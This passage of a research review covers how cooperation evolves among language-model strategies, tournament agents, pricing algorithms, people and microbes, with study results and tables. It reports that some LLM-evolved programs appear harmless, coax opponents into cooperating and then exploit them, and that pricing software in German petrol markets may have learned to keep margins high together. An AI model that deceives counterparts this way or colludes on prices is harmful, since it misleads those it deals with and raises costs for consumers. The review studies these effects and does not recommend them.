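| Willis and colleagues, 2 models | 13% | 23% | 46% | 57% |
| May 2026, 4 models | 13% | 29% | 42% | 65% |
| August 2026, 4 Chinese models | 13% | 35% | 42% | 68% |

With different models, aggression was still at a disadvantage when there was no noise. From an equal start, it took over less often than chance would predict in all 30 combinations of model and prompt, and at most 27% of the time. In all ten models, self-criticism through the Refine prompt again narrowed the gap between what aggressive and cooperative strategies earned. An owner who asks a model to improve its strategy may therefore also make aggression more viable.

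Differences between companies were less consistent. With the Default prompt and an equal start, aggression won 4% of runs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it fell from 14% for GPT-4o to 2% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Among Google's models, it won 2% of runs for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Chinese models ranged from 1% for Qwen3-Max to 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and averaged 5%, the same as the four models tested in May.

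Zúñiga Bolívar also reports that the cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of 12 combinations in May, after a correction for incomplete sets of Gemini strategies, and in 6 of 12 in August. This difference means little, because cooperative and neutral strategies behave so similarly that which of them wins more often is largely chance. When DeepSeek V4 recoded about a tenth of the Chinese models' strategies, the count of 6 rose to 9, while aggression's share of wins changed by at most 4 percentage points.

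In the May study, each company's model translated its own strategies into code, so differences in coding skill may look like differences in attitude. In August, GPT-5.4 Mini translated all of them. Both repetitions also used only one set of strategies for each model and prompt. Running selection 500 times reduces the random error in that process, but another 25 strategies might still have behaved differently.

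Newer models may do worse in larger populations. As Zúñiga Bolívar points out, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* reports worse outcomes for the group with newer models. That study uses hundreds of agents and a different rule for copying success, and nobody has yet tested which difference explains the conflict.

### When the game is likely to end soon

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had models choose every move and told them the chance that the match would end after each round. The chance was 10%, 25% or 75%, so matches lasted about ten, four or 1.3 rounds on average. They varied the chance partly to make memorised answers less useful.

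Let γ be the chance of another round. In theory, with Axelrod's payoffs, cooperating with a grim trigger player is better than defecting if 3/(1 − γ) > 5 + γ/(1 − γ), which simplifies to γ > 1/2. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium when the chance of the game ending after each round is 10% or 25%, but not when it is 75%.

The population had 24 players, with two copies each of ten classical strategies and two language models. After every player had played every other, Payne and Alloui-Cros multiplied each strategy's number of copies by the square of its relative score (its average score per move divided by the average across strategies). They rounded the results and restored the total to 24. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini cooperated and how many copies of each remained in the fifth and last phase.

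| Chance of ending | Gemini cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated | Gemini copies | GPT-4o mini copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |

Gemini's play changed as theory predicts, but GPT-4o mini became more cooperative when the future mattered least, and it was extinct by the third phase. The only survivors in that run were Gemini and a version of tit-for-tat that opens with defection. They defect against each other, so selection led to a population that earned about 1 per round, although mutual cooperation would have earned 3.

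The models also explained each move. In the run with a 75% chance of ending, Gemini once miscalculated the expected length of a match as four rounds and cooperated for that reason. Payne and Alloui-Cros take such mistakes as evidence that the written reasoning shapes the move. They ran each condition only once, so the population counts are less reliable than the large change in Gemini's behaviour.

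In the run with a 25% chance of ending, no strategy gained or lost a copy. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that this level of risk lets different strategies coexist, but rounding is a simpler explanation. A strategy with two copies gains a third only if it scores about 12% above average, and loses one only if it scores about 13% below. Rounding removes smaller differences at every update, so they don't add up however many phases there are.

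Another run had four copies each of three language models (Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Gemini), a player that moves at random, and a program that infers its opponent's strategy from its moves. All three models cooperated in more than 90% of rounds. In the round after an opponent exploited it, Claude cooperated 63% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47% and Gemini 9%. Claude, the most forgiving model, finished with five copies, behind Gemini with six and ahead of GPT-4o mini with three.

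*Do LLMs Possess Strategic Intelligence* describes a larger tournament, with 12 models, 13 classical strategies and 3 learning algorithms. It also had five phases in which each player's success determined its number of copies. Most models kept cooperating even when matches were likely to be short, and only GPT-5-mini adapted well to the expected length. Google models also took part, so the contrast Payne and Alloui-Cros found between a flexible Gemini and an inflexible OpenAI model doesn't extend to the two companies' models in general.

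It also means that cooperation in these tournaments isn't always a response to incentives. Recent models defect almost every time when prompted to play a single round and maximise their own points, but many of the models in the tournament apparently didn't apply the same reasoning to a repeated game that would probably end soon.

### Prompts and programs that evolve

In the tournaments so far, selection changes how common each strategy is but can't improve any of them. Other researchers let the strategies themselves change. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* follows 50 GPT-4o agents that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a network. Each agent's strategy is a prompt in English, French or Hindi. Over 100 generations, successful prompts spread and mutation alters them.

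Cooperation persisted in all three languages and on every network. It was highest on networks with a few well-connected hubs. It swung widely when all agents were connected to each other or to a single centre, and on those networks, agents that cooperated more didn't reliably earn more. Son and colleagues' Q-learners likewise defected more when they had many connections.

The mix of strategies stayed balanced with English prompts, fluctuated most with French ones, and drifted towards defection with Hindi ones. The payoffs don't depend on the language, so these differences must come from how the model reads or rewrites the prompts, or from chance. A company that translates an agent's instructions could therefore change how the agent plays without meaning to.

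Strategies evolved as program code can be cooperative or deceptive. In *Code Driven Game Theoretic Evolution of LLM Agents as Holistic Strategy Generators*, a model writes a strategy in Python, then uses the tournament results to write improved versions. New versions compete against a changing collection of strong earlier ones. With five models, this process regularly found cooperative programs that beat standard reciprocal strategies. It also produced programs that appeared harmless at first, encouraged the opponent to cooperate, and then exploited it.

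Willis and colleagues consider it an advantage of written strategies that people can inspect the code before using it. These deceptive programs make inspection more important, because a short trial match might end before they start exploiting their opponent.

### What counts as a generation

The word "generation" covers very different amounts of change in these studies.

| Study | One generation or step | What the copy inherits | Source of new variants |
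|---|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues, and both repetitions | One of 12 players replaced | An attitude | None |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | All 24 places reallocated | A classical strategy or a language model | None, except in one run |
| *Do LLMs Possess Strategic Intelligence* | One of five phases of play and selection | A place in the tournament for that type of agent | None described |
| *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* | One round of copying and mutation among 50 agents | A prompt | Changes to the prompt |
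| *Code Driven Game Theoretic Evolution* | One cycle of play and rewriting | Program code | A model that has studied the results |

Each Moran step replaces one of 12 players, so 12 steps make one turnover, meaning as many replacements as there are players. In an example from Willis and colleagues, the run ended after 29 steps, or about 2.4 turnovers. Payne and Alloui-Cros's five phases contain four updates, but each update can change the whole population.

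These processes differ greatly from biological reproduction. A copied agent can play at once, whereas an animal has to grow up first. In the Moran runs, a copy inherits only an attitude, rather than a particular strategy, and draws a new program from that attitude for each match. The language model stays the same throughout, so GPT-4o is unchanged after 100 generations of prompts.

Variation is also directed toward a higher score when a model rewrites its code after reading the results, whereas biological mutations arise regardless of whether they would be useful. Researchers also choose how strong selection is. A strategy that scores 20% above average grows by 44% under the squared rule of Payne and Alloui-Cros, before rounding, but by 20% if growth is proportional to score.

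The time per generation depends mainly on how often the researchers call a model. In the August study, Kimi K2.5 took about 80 seconds to write one strategy. A newer version, K2.6, took 288 seconds, which was too slow and expensive for the full experiment. Once the strategies are written as code, selection can run for thousands of steps without calling the model again.

### Starting mix, mutation and noise

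**Starting mix.** Without noise, starting with an aggressive majority raised aggression's average chance of taking over from 13% to between 42% and 46%. That was still below its 67% starting share, so selection usually worked against aggression even when it was common. Only GLM-5.1 with the Prose prompt exceeded 67%, at 70%.

De Curtò and de Zarzà, in *Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination*, found that the starting level of cooperation also mattered in a network of 40 agents. Each agent adjusted its probability of cooperating by imitating successful neighbours, learning from its own payoffs and taking advice from a language model. Populations settled at low cooperation if their average probability started below about 0.35, and at high cooperation if it started above that.

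When de Curtò and de Zarzà forced 15% of the agents to defect, cooperation recovered within eight steps, but it did not recover when they forced 30% to defect. When the language model alone decided how to change the probabilities, cooperation levelled off at 55% and did not respond to the shock. The recovery therefore came from the programmed rules for imitation and learning, so it isn't evidence that language models restore cooperation on their own.

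The Moran runs have no mutation, so an attitude that dies out never returns and every run ends with a uniform population. The runs show which attitude wins from a given starting population, but not whether it would keep out new rivals for long.

Payne and Alloui-Cros tested a limited form of mutation by adding a randomly moving player in each phase of a run with a 10% chance of ending. The program that infers its opponent's strategy grew from two copies to seven without the random player, but only to four with it, level with generous tit-for-tat. With the random player, Gemini rose from two copies to three, and both models forgave defections more often. Since there was only one run of each kind, chance could explain the small differences in the number of copies. The added player was always of the same type, whereas mutation in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* can produce new prompts.

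Of the three, noise weakens the case for cooperation most. From an equal start, it made aggression more successful in all 30 combinations of model and prompt. For the Chinese models, the average rose from 13% to 35%, slightly above chance. Qwen3-Max with the Default prompt rose from 1% to 44%.

If each player's move flips 10% of the time, at least one move flips in 19% of rounds. Mutual cooperation between two reciprocators therefore lasts only about five rounds before an accident. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise hides aggression, because a player can't tell whether a defection was deliberate. Their payoffs suggest that noise also leaves cooperators with little advantage, so chance plays a larger part in which strategies take over. When two of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies met, noise cut their average payoff from 2.99 to 2.07 with the Default prompt.

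Chance can't explain every case, though. When the game was noisy and most of the population started out aggressive, aggression took over in 77% of runs for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 80% for GLM-5.1 with the Prose prompt, well above its 67% starting share. In both repetitions, the models also wrote new strategies for the noisy game, so the comparison combines the effects of noise and of different strategies.

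A strategy that copes with noise must forgive accidents without inviting exploitation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to this with the Refine prompt, where the cooperative attitude won 39% of runs without noise and 41% with it. The model's average result was better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but Zúñiga Bolívar doesn't treat this as firm evidence of progress because the older figures come from a separate study with fewer runs.

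### Negotiation instead of a payoff table

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025; *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026) tested agents that bargain in words instead of choosing between the two moves of a prisoner's dilemma. People from more than 40 countries wrote and refined prompts for the agents, which then met in a round-robin tournament of over 180,000 negotiations across several scenarios. Axelrod's tournament inspired the competition, according to the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School.

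Negotiators can often create value by finding a deal that suits both sides, but they also compete over how to divide that value. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming value for themselves. The warm agents' success resembles that of nice strategies in Axelrod's tournaments. The dominant agents' results show that an agent can also profit by taking a larger share, as extortion strategies do.

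Warmth in conversation differs from cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, since an agent can be friendly and still insist on a high price. The link between warmth and success may partly reflect the skill of the people who wrote warm prompts. Some successful techniques, such as telling an agent to reason step by step before it replied, had no close human counterpart.

The competition also didn't copy winning agents into a new generation. People revised the prompts, so any improvement came from human learning as well as from the models. The results support the finding that a cooperative manner can succeed against many different opponents, but they don't show whether warm agents would spread under selection. Companies may soon provide evidence on that, since Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers (MIT Sloan, 2026).

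## Observations of algorithms in real markets

Researchers studying a real market usually see only prices, whereas in a simulation they choose the learning algorithm and can read the strategy it ends up with. Companies rarely reveal what pricing software they use or when they adopted it, as Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) point out in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*. Researchers therefore have to work out which sellers use an algorithm before they can study its effect on prices.

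### Finding the algorithms in German petrol prices

The main field study covers petrol stations in Germany. Since 2013, stations have had to report every price change to a government office almost immediately, and apps and websites publish the prices. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used these records for 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. According to trade publications, pricing software based on machine learning became widely available in Germany in 2017.

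The researchers looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price each day, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival's change. For each measure, they tested every week in a long window as a possible break and kept the week with the strongest evidence. A single break could have many causes, so they classed a station as an adopter of algorithmic pricing only if at least two of its breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in mid-2017.

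The timing supports this method, but a manager who started checking rivals' prices more often or a simple program with fixed rules could produce similar breaks. A station that adopted software before 2016 would look like one that never did.

It's also unclear which software the stations used. A trade magazine reported that a program from the Danish company a2i Systems had been available in Germany since the summer of 2017, but a2i told the researchers that it had never been active there. The published description of a2i's program mentions a neural network that learns from past data, but no deliberate experiments with prices. The omission matters because programs that only learn from rivals' past behaviour and then choose the best price for the moment can't reach a collusive equilibrium. Other suppliers reveal even less. It's therefore unknown whether the stations used the kind of reinforcement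 learning that economists simulate.

### What happened to margins

A station's margin, its price before value-added tax minus the wholesale price, averaged 8.3 cents per litre. When Assad and colleagues compared margins directly, adoption seemed to make almost no difference. This comparison could hide an effect, because stations choose whether to adopt, and those that do may differ from the rest in management or local conditions.

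The researchers therefore used an instrument, which is a factor that affects adoption but should have no other effect on the station's margin. Their instrument was the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted the software. A brand's headquarters can pay part of the cost of new technology or train staff to use it, so a station is more likely to adopt the software if its brand supports it, regardless of local conditions. Using only the differences in adoption that this share explains, they found that adoption raised the average margin by 0.8 cents, or about 9%.

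Software could raise margins without affecting competition, for example by predicting demand better. In that case, stations with no competitor in their postcode should benefit too. Their margins rose by a statistically insignificant 0.3 cents, compared with 0.9 cents for stations that had competitors. However, the estimate for stations without competitors is too imprecise to rule out a rise of 0.9 cents for them as well, which weakens the evidence that the software affected competition.

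Postcodes with exactly two stations provide a better test. The confidence intervals here follow from the paper's standard errors.

| Stations that adopted | Change in average margin, cents per litre | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two | −0.8 | −2.4 to 0.8 |
| Both | +3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |

The average margin rose by about 38% when both stations adopted algorithmic pricing, but did not change significantly when only one did. Reciprocity would produce this pattern, because keeping prices high is profitable for a station only if its rival does the same.

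The stations' behaviour also fits. When both stations had adopted algorithmic pricing, the probability that one responded to the other's price cut with its own within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points. This increase is partly built in, because response time was one of the markers used to identify adoption. But that doesn't explain why stations became quicker to follow price cuts but not price rises. The station that usually charged more also stopped undercutting its rival, which it had previously done on about one day in ten.

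The instrument is the weak point, because if a brand introduced the software together with a new pricing policy, the estimated effect of the software would include the effect of the policy. When the researchers replaced each station's brand with a random one as a check, the effect disappeared. A general trend is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the check doesn't rule out other changes within the station's own brand.

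The estimates also changed between versions of the study. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) reported the first set in an earlier version of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article with the same main title, summarise the version that a journal accepted.

| Version | Markers of adoption | Window for two breaks | Adopters | Average rise in margin | Rise where all stations adopted |
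|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Number and size of price changes, response time | 8 weeks | 30% | 9% | 28% (two stations) |
| 2021 | The same three | 4 weeks | 30% | 9% | 38% (two stations) |
| Accepted version | Number of price changes, response time, reactions to oil prices and to weather | 4 weeks | 20% | 15% | Almost 40% (two or three stations) |

The 2020 version also used local broadband quality as an instrument, on the grounds that the software needs a good connection. This made the estimated effect on a station's margin about five times as large, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The finding that margins rise only when every station adopts the software appears in every revision, including the published article by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024).

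Even if the software caused the rise, competing programs may not have learned to cooperate. Two stations might have bought the same program, and its supplier could then coordinate their prices. The price records don't show which happened. In US lawsuits, customers have alleged this kind of coordination through a shared supplier. Clark and Ershov count more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, whose software landlords use to set rents, and mention a similar case against hotel operators in Las Vegas.

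### How long margins took to rise

Assad and colleagues also estimated how the effects varied with the time since both stations in a postcode had adopted. The last column is the increase in the probability of following a rival's price cut within five minutes.

| Time since both adopted | Change in margin, cents per litre | Change in response to price cuts, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 0.6 | 6 |
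| 7 to 12 months | 1.2 | 8 |
| More than 12 months | 3.9 | 23 |

The changes in margin during the first year were not significant at the 95% level. The researchers conclude that the programs gradually learned to avoid competing. If the programs had instead been bad at competing, margins would have jumped at once and perhaps fallen later as the programs improved.

A delay of about a year is a reasonable summary, but the estimates were already rising before then. The estimate for the later period is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 7.4 cents. Most stations adopted in mid-2017 and the data end in December 2018, so they can be observed for only about 18 months, which is too short to show where margins settled. Frick gives the delay as a couple of years, which is longer than the data could show for most stations.

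The records also don't show who was learning. The supplier could have updated the program, or station owners could have changed its settings after seeing how rivals reacted. One supplier claims that 80–90% of owners keep the default settings, which makes changes by owners a less likely explanation.

Assad and colleagues consider the delay consistent with the simulations of Calvano and colleagues, in which profits barely changed for the first 500,000 periods. That many periods would take about a year at one price a minute, but decades at the hourly pace Frick gives for German stations. If the German programs did learn to collude, they needed far fewer price changes than the simulated Q-learners. This may be because suppliers train the programs on past prices and sales before stations use them.

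### How long people took

Human sellers can also learn to keep prices high together. Byrne and de Roos (2019), in *Learning to Coordinate*, followed every petrol station in Perth, Australia, from 2001 to 2015. By law, stations must submit the next day's prices by 2 p.m. and can't change them for 24 hours once they take effect. This makes the market unusually close to a theoretical repeated game, because all sellers choose at the same time, once a day, and can later see exactly what the others chose.

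Petrol prices in Perth moved in cycles, jumping by about 11 cents per litre and then falling by one or two cents a day until the next jump. Before April 2009, the jumps came on various days of the week. BP, the largest retailer, then used its own prices to lead the others towards a common pattern and to test whether they would follow. Jumps began to occur mostly on Thursdays. After a price war between BP and its rival Caltex in December 2009 and January 2010, daily cuts settled at two cents. With these two conventions, each firm knew what to expect from the others, and the pattern was fully stable by August 2012.

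Perth's average margins began to grow in March 2010. They were 4.85 cents per litre before that month and 10.01 cents after it, but margins were also rising elsewhere in Australia. Perth's margin rose 1.0 to 3.5 cents more than margins in other cities, depending on the years included.

The whole transition took more than three years, but the German study measures the time until margins began to rise. The two markets look similar on that measure.

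| | Perth, people | Germany, pricing software |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of price changes | Once a day | About once an hour |
| Start of the count | First regular Thursday jumps | Both stations adopt |
| Time until margins clearly rose | 11 months | About a year |
| Price choices in that time | About 330 | Several thousand |

The German stations changed prices far more often, but their margins didn't rise any sooner in wall-clock time. The starting points are not strictly comparable, because BP had established itself as a price leader before April 2009 and the people in Perth may have begun learning earlier than the table indicates. Perth is also a case where coordination succeeded, so we can't tell from it how often human sellers try to coordinate and fail. The records contain prices but not managers' reasons for setting them, so Byrne and de Roos had to infer those reasons.

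More frequent pricing may have slowed coordination among human sellers. In UNSW Business School's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*, Byrne says that Perth reached its new pricing pattern far faster than Melbourne, where sellers could change prices during the day. The Melbourne firms fought for most of five years over who would benefit from the timing of price changes. Perth's daily limit removed that source of dispute. In a talk, *Negotiating Coordination*, Byrne (2026) described petrol sellers who bargained through their prices for three years, with several kinds of price war, before they found a way to signal and share the gains. The two cities differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that more frequent pricing caused the longer dispute.

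### Online sellers that update at different speeds

Prices can also rise because one seller updates faster than another, even if neither learns to collude. Brown and MacKay modelled this and found evidence of algorithmic pricing among online sellers of medicines. Assad and colleagues summarise the model's main prediction as higher prices and margins in markets where sellers' pricing technology differs more.

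The simulated market of Calvano and colleagues can illustrate the mechanism. If both firms choose prices simultaneously and only once, each charges 1.47. Suppose instead that one firm sets its price for a week, while the other can reset its price within minutes and always chooses its best reply. If the slow firm raises its price, the fast firm charges more too, so the slow firm loses fewer customers than it otherwise would. These results come from calculating each firm's best choice.

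| | Price | Profit per 100 potential customers |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm, if both choose at once | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| Slow firm | 1.64 | 23.7 |
| Fast firm | 1.55 | 29.5 |

Both firms earn more than they would if they set prices at the same time, and the fast firm gains more because it can undercut a price that the slow firm can't change. Neither firm punishes the other. The slow firm benefits from moving first, as the slower side did in the theory of extorting hosts, but much less than its rival does.

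Assad and colleagues say the model appears to fit the market for cold medicines, but their results for German petrol don't support it. The model predicts higher margins where only one of two stations has adopted the software. They found no significant change in margins in those markets, or at stations whose rival had adopted it. Stations without the software may already have changed their prices often enough to keep the difference in speed small.

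Price records show how often each online seller updates its prices, but finding out whether faster sellers earn more also requires data on sales and costs. Frequent updates don't show that a seller's algorithm is learning, either. To detect algorithmic sellers on Amazon, Chen and colleagues looked for prices that closely tracked a target, such as the lowest price on offer for the same product, but a seller can track a target with one fixed rule.

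### Fast reactions without learning

Matching a rival's price cut quickly makes undercutting less profitable, whether a program learned to do this or a person wrote the rule. A station that cuts its price has 24 hours to attract extra customers if its rival takes a day to match the cut, but only 1/288 as long if the rival takes five minutes.

In 2015, Shell introduced such a rule in Germany, promising customers with a loyalty card that each of its stations would match the lowest price among the ten nearest stations within 30 minutes. Two studies cited by Assad and colleagues found that average petrol prices then rose very quickly. The rule involved no learning, and because Shell had announced it, rivals knew in advance how its stations would respond. The policy predates the data on pricing software, and the results for that software held up when the researchers excluded Shell stations and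 their direct competitors.

The same distinction applies to financial markets, where trading programs can react to each other in a fraction of a second. A price swing too brief for a person to respond to would show that machines were interacting at high speed, but not that any of them had changed its strategy, because programs with fixed rules can trigger each other's trades just as quickly. To detect learning, researchers would need to see a program respond differently to the same market conditions at different times.

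The Perth records end in January 2015 and the German records in December 2018, before companies had language-model agents that could act for them. Such agents start with some knowledge of markets, so the delay of about a year in both places is a poor guide to how long they would take to raise prices.

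## How fast strategies change in organisms, people and machines

In the petrol markets, margins took about a year to rise, whether people or software set the prices. Simulated Q-learners can settle on high prices within seconds, and a strain of microbes that exploits its neighbours can overtake them in a day. These cases involve different games, and researchers measure the speed of change in different units.

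For a contest between two strategies, the replicator equation supplies a common measure. If x and y are the two shares and f_x and f_y the payoffs, then

d ln(x/y)/dt = f_x − f_y

The ratio of the shares therefore doubles at regular intervals while the payoff difference stays the same. In the one-shot donation game with c = 1, the ratio of defectors to cooperators doubles every 0.69 units of time. For the actor-critic learner with a step size of 0.01, it doubles every 69 updates. The same calculation works for any measured change in shares.

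### Microbes that share and microbes that take

Yeast can't absorb table sugar directly. It makes an enzyme that splits the sugar just outside the cell, and about 99% of the resulting sugars drift away to feed other cells. A cell that makes the enzyme is a cooperator, and one without the gene is a defector, which biologists call a cheater. Raj and Saini (2024), in *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation*, mixed the two in equal numbers. After one day there were three cooperators for every seven cheaters, so the ratio of cheaters to cooperators was doubling about every 20 hours. On sugars that need no splitting, the two strains stayed equally common, which shows that cooperating caused the loss.

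Every 24 hours, the researchers moved a hundredth of each culture into fresh liquid. A population has to double about 6.7 times to recover, so each day counts as 6.7 generations. After 200 generations, or about 30 days, cooperators outnumbered cheaters seven to three in all six cultures. The cooperators had duplicated stretches of DNA that help cells take up sugar, which probably let them spread by keeping more of what they produced instead of sharing it. Cooperators that evolved without cheaters also became better at competing against them, so the change was not a response to being exploited.

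The recovery was much slower than the initial loss, with the ratio doubling about every 12 days. On the first day, selection acted only on two strains that already existed. After that, the recovery depended on useful mutations arising in the cooperators.

The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* has a similar dilemma when it lives on milk protein, because it must release an enzyme to digest the protein. Feng, Kostylev and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of cheater invasion in a cooperating population of Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, added mutants that do not make the enzyme. The mutants grew from 1% of the population to 24% in 24 hours, so their ratio to the cooperators doubled about every five hours. When they started at 10%, they reached only 17% in 12 hours, a doubling time of about 14 hours. Cheaters gain most when they are rare, because nearly all their neighbours are then cooperators they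 can exploit.

Feng and colleagues also repeated the test with a mutation that roughly doubled the peak growth rate of both strains. The general pattern of invasion stayed the same, as the rescaling argument predicts when everything speeds up together. But when the researchers added adenosine to the food, the cheaters could not invade. The genetic switch that turns on the shared enzyme also turns on an enzyme that digests adenosine inside the cell, so a cheater with a broken switch loses that private benefit too.

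If a culture starts without cheaters, mutation has to produce them first. Feng and colleagues report that cheaters emerge within 10 to 14 days of daily transfers and usually settle at 30–50% of the population. *Bacterial Quorum Sensing and Microbial Community Interactions* reports that they emerge in fewer than 100 generations. Results varied more among strains adapted to the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis. In *RhlR-mediated cooperation in cystic fibrosis-adapted isolates of Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, cheaters appeared in three of four strains over 30 days (more than 100 generations). In two of those strains, cheaters became common and the culture's total growth fell, as expected in a prisoner's dilemma.

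Viruses can also play the game. *Experimental Evolution Studies in Φ6 Cystovirus* (Singhal, Balitactac and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Turner and Chao in which a virus evolved for 250 generations with about five virus particles to each bacterium. One evolved virus reproduced better than its ancestor when the two shared a cell, but less well when alone. An infection takes 70 to 120 minutes, so 250 in a row would take 12 to 21 days, plus the time for transfers between hosts.

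The length of a generation therefore varies. The yeast averaged one generation every 3.6 hours. In *Selection on non-social traits limits the invasion of social cheats*, the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* went through about six in 48 hours, or one every eight hours. The researchers kept the test short so that useful mutations unrelated to cheating had no time to spread. Over longer periods, a strain can become more common for reasons unrelated to the game.

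### People over an hour, a month and a millennium

People can change strategy without waiting for a new generation. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 students play one repeated prisoner's dilemma after another, with randomly chosen partners, for about 50 minutes. The researchers varied the chance of another round and the reward for mutual cooperation.

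When cooperation could not be an equilibrium, 29% of students cooperated on the first move of games that began in the first ten rounds of a session, but only 5.5% did in games that began after 110 rounds. The ratio of students who opened by defecting to those who opened by cooperating doubled about every 40 rounds, which took less than 20 minutes. Opening moves are only a rough guide to whole strategies.

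Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, the result depended on how risky it was to cooperate. Cooperation is called risk dominant if grim trigger is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to use grim trigger or always defect. The rate of opening with cooperation rose from 47% to 71% over the same number of rounds when cooperation was risk dominant, but drifted down from 31% to 22% when it was an equilibrium but not risk dominant. Students also learned from their partners, and in all six versions of the game they were more likely to open with cooperation if their last partner had done so.

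An hour is too short to show where such changes end. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) had the same 94 people play about 375 games each online over 20 weekdays. Every game had exactly ten rounds, so backward induction leads to defection throughout. In an earlier study of 20 to 30 games, players defected a little sooner as they gained experience, and the researchers expected cooperation to disappear eventually.

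At first the new players did the same, but the timing of the first defection stopped changing significantly after the seventh day. About 40% of players never adopted early defection and kept cooperating until their partner defected, although this earned them less than the others. Their presence made it worthwhile for selfish players to cooperate through most of each game. Players also lost some of what they had learned between one day and the next. Cooperation in the ninth round was about 17 percentage points higher in the first game of a new day than in the last game of the day before.

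Individuals may switch more often than these averages suggest. In a ten-period experiment in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, only 26% of people kept the same strategy throughout. How fast people adjust also depends on whether games become longer or shorter. In *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma Games*, Arechar, Kouchaki and Rand (2018) moved people between games that were likely to continue and games that were likely to stop. Cooperation was high from the first game when the games became longer, but some of the old cooperation lingered for a few games when they became shorter.

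The speed of imitation is harder to measure. Evolutionary models often assume that people copy whoever earns more, but Grujić and Lenaerts note in *Do people imitate when making decisions?* (2020) that there was little or no evidence of this in games played on networks. *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010) placed people on a virtual grid and found that they changed strategy spontaneously more often than many models assume. A behaviour can therefore appear in many places at once without spreading from person to person.

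For change over longer periods, *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) compared 573 archaeological rates of change in human artefacts, such as arrowheads and pots, with 503 rates in animal bodies. Over a year, a typical dimension changes by 2.2% in artefacts and 1.4% in animals. Over 1,000 years, the figures are 42% and 6%. The size of a pot spreads by teaching and copying, although it isn't a strategy in a game.

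Perreault also found that both kinds of change look slower over longer intervals, partly because reversals cancel earlier changes. The yeast show the same effect, moving quickly one way on the first day and slowly back over the next month. Multiplying a one-day rate by 365 therefore isn't a reliable way to estimate change over a year.

### The speeds side by side

The table adds three machine cases from earlier sections. "Measured" means researchers reported the figure, and "calculated" means it follows from other figures.

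| Case | What changed | Rounds, updates or generations | Wall-clock time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast, existing cheaters | Cheaters rose from 50% to 70% | About 6.7 generations (calculated) | 1 day (measured) |
| Yeast, evolving cooperators | Cooperators rose from 30% to 70% | About 200 generations (measured) | About 30 days (calculated) |
| *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, new cheaters | Cheaters emerged by mutation | Fewer than 100 generations (measured) | 10–14 days (measured) |
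| Students, cooperation not an equilibrium | Opening cooperation fell from 29% to 5.5% | About 110 rounds (measured) | Within about 50 minutes (measured) |
| Online players, ten-round games | First defections came earlier, then stabilised | About 1,400 rounds (calculated) | 7 weekdays (measured), about 4 hours of play (calculated) |
| Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues | Strategies settled, mostly on high prices | About 850,000 rounds, with an update after each (measured) | A few seconds (measured) |
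| Strategies written by language models | One attitude took over a population of 12 | 29 replacements (measured), or 2.4 turnovers (calculated) | About 2 hours (calculated) |
| German petrol stations with pricing software | Margins rose where both stations had adopted | Several thousand price changes (calculated) | About a year (measured) |

The two-hour figure for language models combines numbers from two studies. Kimi K2.5 takes 80 seconds to write a strategy, so writing 75 one after another takes 100 minutes. Twelve players form 66 pairs. If every pair plays a 1,000-round match for each of 29 replacements, they play about 1.9 million rounds, which adds 32 minutes at a millisecond per round. Writing the strategies in parallel would remove most of the 100 minutes.

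The Q-learners changed their strategies fastest in wall-clock time because their rounds lasted only a few millionths of a second, compared with 20 to 30 seconds for the students. They needed several thousand times as many rounds as the students did. The games differ, since the Q-learners chose among 15 prices and the students between two moves, but a factor that large suggests that the Q-learners learned less from each round.

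Machines lose their speed advantage once rounds last an hour. The petrol stations took longer to raise their margins than the bacteria took to evolve new cheaters. So strategies don't always change faster in machines than in living things.

### What sets a machine's pace

Computation limits how fast strategies can change when the whole game takes place inside a computer. More processors help only with work that can happen at the same time. Suppose an update needs 64 games of 100 rounds, and two language models take five seconds over each round. The games take almost nine hours if played one after another, but a little over eight minutes if played all at once. Adding more processors can't shorten those eight minutes, because each round depends on the one before. If learning requires 1,000 updates, each building on the last, the games alone take nearly six days. Faster processors or shorter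 written reasoning would reduce this time.

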